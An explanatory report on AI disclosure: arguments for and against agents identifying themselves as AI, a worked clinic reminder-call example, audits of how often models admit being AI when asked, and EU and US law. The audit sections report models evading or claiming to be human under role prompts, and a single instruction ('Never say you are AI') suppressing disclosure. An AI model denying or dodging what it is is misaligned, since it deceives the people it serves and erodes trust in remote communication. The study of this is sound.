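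The last argument is that concealment can harm people outside the conversation. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) warn in *Disclosure By Design* that if people often meet AI systems they can't recognise, they may become suspicious of everyone they deal with remotely. Human callers would then have to prove that they are human, much as people may distrust a real photograph that looks artificial. The company that conceals its AI suffers little of this harm, so it has no reason to take it into account.

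The argument from dignity seems to cover any conversation, however trivial, while the other arguments depend on what is at stake. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted by Nature Middle East (2019), hopes for a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

### The case against a strict duty

If people get worse service only because they are prejudiced against machines, a strict duty to disclose may hurt the people it is meant to protect. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare concealment to orchestra auditions in which musicians play out of the jury's sight. Juries accept this because it helps them choose better musicians, and people might similarly accept not knowing whether a machine is helping them.

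The researchers acknowledge one weakness in this comparison. Blind auditions are fair to musicians as well as useful to orchestras, but nobody needs to be fair to a machine. It seems more important that the jury can see the screen and knows information is missing, while someone who mistakes an AI caller for a person does not know there is anything to find out. The closer parallel is the group in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment who knew their partner might be using ChatGPT. They had agreed to take part under that uncertainty, and they treated their partners no worse.

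It also matters whether the prejudice is a mistake. Someone who hangs up because she thinks the machine will get her booking wrong is mistaken if it makes fewer errors than the staff. But someone who feels less bound by a promise to a machine has not made a factual error, and neither has someone who prefers talking to people. Concealment corrects for the first person's mistake, but it makes the second feel bound to a person who does not exist and overrides the third's preference. The experiments measure how much disclosure changes people's behaviour, but they rarely show which of these reasons caused the change.

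### A reminder call from a clinic

A clinic's appointment reminder calls are a good test of these arguments because they benefit the patient as well as the clinic. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 patients turn up without a reminder, 870 after a call from an AI that says it is automated, and 900 after the same call from an AI that passes for a receptionist. Disclosure would then cause 30 more patients to miss their appointments, and some of them might become seriously ill.

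Profiting from a false belief is less objectionable here than on a sales call, since the clinic isn't using the belief to sell the patient anything. But it matters why disclosure changes what the 30 patients do. If they hang up because they expect a recording that can't reschedule, the disclosure misleads them about the service, and clearer wording might fix that. If they attend only because they don't want to let the friendly receptionist down, the call works by making them feel obliged to someone who doesn't exist.

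In that case the clinic could mention the real person the patient would let down. The AI could say that it is the clinic's automated assistant and that Dr Patel has kept half an hour free on Tuesday. No study has tested this wording, but in earlier experiments people responded better to AI when they were told why the task suited an algorithm, or when the AI spoke more naturally. A fair test would compare concealment with the best honest call the clinic can make, which may lose fewer than 30 patients.

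Concealment can also harm the clinic's other calls. Suppose its nurses phone 2,000 patients with test results, and 2 percent hang up because they have heard that the clinic passes off machines as human callers. Those 40 failed calls outnumber the 30 appointments that concealment saved. If the news never gets out, the calculation favours concealment. That is uncomfortable because the benefit then depends on patients not learning about a practice that affects them.

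The clinic could also ask for permission in advance. A registration form could explain that reminders may come from staff or from an AI that doesn't identify itself, and let patients choose to receive only calls in which the AI does. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had this kind of general policy in mind. The result for uncertain partners in Dvorak and colleagues' games suggests that such a notice might barely reduce attendance, though a game between strangers is very different from a doctor's appointment. If the notice worked, the clinic would have little excuse for concealing the AI from patients who had not agreed to it.

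### When and how an agent could identify itself

Only disclosure at the start lets people decide whether to have the conversation at all. But that is also when they know least about how well the agent works, which is why disclosure did so much damage on the loan calls. On a screen, a label can tell people less obtrusively, and Gausen and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude and the companion service Character.AI both display one in small type. On a phone call, the agent has to say that it is an AI.

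Gausen and colleagues propose that all conversational AI should, at minimum, say it is an AI whenever someone directly asks. This suits people who want to talk to a fictional character without constant reminders. The researchers distinguish questions about what the system is, such as "Are you a human?", from questions about a role it is playing, such as "Are you my girlfriend?". An AI can answer yes to the second kind without denying that it is an AI. It can be harder to judge whether a question is sincere, since someone writing a detective story with an AI may ask the detective "Are you human?" as part of the story.

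One option considered was a universal password, such as "AI alert", that would always make a system identify itself. It was rejected because many people would never learn it, an English phrase would be less useful to speakers of other languages, and anyone who wanted to disable it would know exactly what to target.

If AI agents say what they are only when asked, the person who lacks that information has to ask for it. Gausen and colleagues accept that this approach cannot help someone who never thinks to ask, such as a parent who hears their child's cloned voice in a fake kidnapping. People may also hesitate to ask. In a later study from the same institute, people trying to find out whether a dating-site match was real were less likely to ask directly, probably because they feared offending a real person.

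If an agent discloses that it is an AI only after the task, a patient can complain or refuse such calls in future, but she has already acted on her false belief. Late disclosure is better suited to correcting that belief than to obtaining consent. The patient also learns that the company waited until it had what it wanted, which may be why late disclosure reduced trust in the source so much in the experiment on health messages.

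A machine-readable signal, such as an inaudible watermark in the voice, could let a telephone display a warning without interrupting the call. The watermark would have to survive compression, and Gausen and colleagues describe detection in live audio as an unsolved problem. Phone makers and networks would also have to cooperate, as the failures of image labelling show. For now, such a signal is more useful for investigating a recorded call than for informing the person who answers it.

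With all these designs, people learn what they are talking to, but they also need to know who is responsible for it. A patient who hears "I'm an AI assistant" still does not know whether the caller works for her clinic, an insurer or a thief. If the agent also names its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, she knows whom to call back or complain to. Naming the principal may not reduce the penalty much, though. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' games knew that ChatGPT was acting for a real person who would keep the money, and they still treated that person worse.

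### What models answer when people ask

The standard of answering truthfully when asked works only if models meet it, and several audits suggest they often don't. In the largest, the UK AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* (2026), researchers gave 784 people in 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31 percent of the replies were direct questions about this. Others were personal questions such as "Are you married?", requests for a task such as a video call, or attempts to trick the system into ignoring its instructions.

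The researchers then asked the direct questions of 17 text models and 6 speech models that had instructions to play a role, such as a bank's customer service agent. The instructions did not mention disclosure. Depending on the model, text models said they were AI in 8 to 92 percent of their answers, and speech models in 10 to 57 percent. In the rest, the models evaded the question or claimed to be human.

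The last column of the table is each model's rate multiplied by the share of replies that contained a direct question. It is a rough estimate of the share of people trying to find out the truth who would learn it, assuming models disclose only when asked directly.

| Text model | Disclosed when asked directly | Share of all questioners who would be told |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 28% |
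| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 4% |

Some indirect questions would presumably also lead to disclosure, which would raise these shares. But the participants had been asked to find out, unlike most people in real conversations. Developers have released newer models since the audit, so the rates may have changed.

The wording of the question explained more of the variation between answers than the choice of model did. People most needed to know they were talking to an AI in scenarios involving deception, such as financial scams, but models disclosed this less often there than in customer service.

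A business can suppress disclosure with a single sentence. When the researchers gave the three best models of each kind the instruction "Never say you are AI," disclosure fell to between 3 and 27 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, which had disclosed in close to 90 percent of answers without a role, fell below 5 percent. Gausen and colleagues' earlier audit of six text models found rates below 1.5 percent under such instructions. Adding a rule that the model must always disclose when asked raised the rate, but it stayed below 25 percent. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, three commercial models told to keep up a human persona did not admit to being an AI in any of 300 attempts.

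Diep's audit of 16 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) is more relevant to most businesses, which do not want to deceive anyone. Diep asked the models how they had acquired their expertise, not whether they were AI, and recorded whether each answer acknowledged being an AI in any way. At least 99.8 percent of answers did so when the model had no professional role. When it had one, the average was 36 percent, ranging from 60 percent for a financial adviser to 24 percent for a neurosurgeon. The role descriptions also differed in other ways, so the profession may not explain that range.

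Diep then tried adding a sentence to the instructions for the neurosurgeon role. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised the disclosure rate only from 23 to 26 percent, while "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 67 percent. The models could therefore disclose that they were AI while playing the role, and many had apparently treated the role as a reason not to. A business that wants its agent to be honest can increase disclosure considerably with one sentence, but a third of the answers still didn't mention that the speaker was an AI.

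### Developers' rules and the law

Under Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who directly and sincerely asks, even when a business has given it another name and personality. The audit results for Opus 4.6 do not necessarily mean that it broke this rule, because *RealityTest* counts an evasive answer as a failure to disclose. But a rule against denial still permits evasion, which leaves a customer who asks plainly not knowing whether she is talking to an AI.

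Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. People must be told by the time of the first interaction, so disclosing only when asked or after the task is not enough. The Act has no exception for calls that work better without a disclosure. A clinic in Paris that bought an AI caller would therefore have to accept some missed appointments or find a better way to announce that the caller is an AI.

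American rules are narrower. California's bot law, as it took effect in July 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its being a bot in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It doesn't cover an appointment reminder call, which isn't online and doesn't sell anything. A later California law requires clinics to disclose when generative AI has produced a message about a patient's health, but it exempts messages about administrative matters such as scheduling appointments. Neither law would require a Los Angeles clinic to disclose that its reminder calls are made by an AI.

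Utah law, as amended in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to disclose this when someone clearly asks. It requires disclosure at the start only in some sensitive dealings with licensed professions. A business subject to this law cannot assume that its model will comply by default. Diep concludes that developers need to test disclosure with the instructions the agent will use, because a model that almost always says it is an AI when it runs as a plain assistant may stop doing so once it has a job title.
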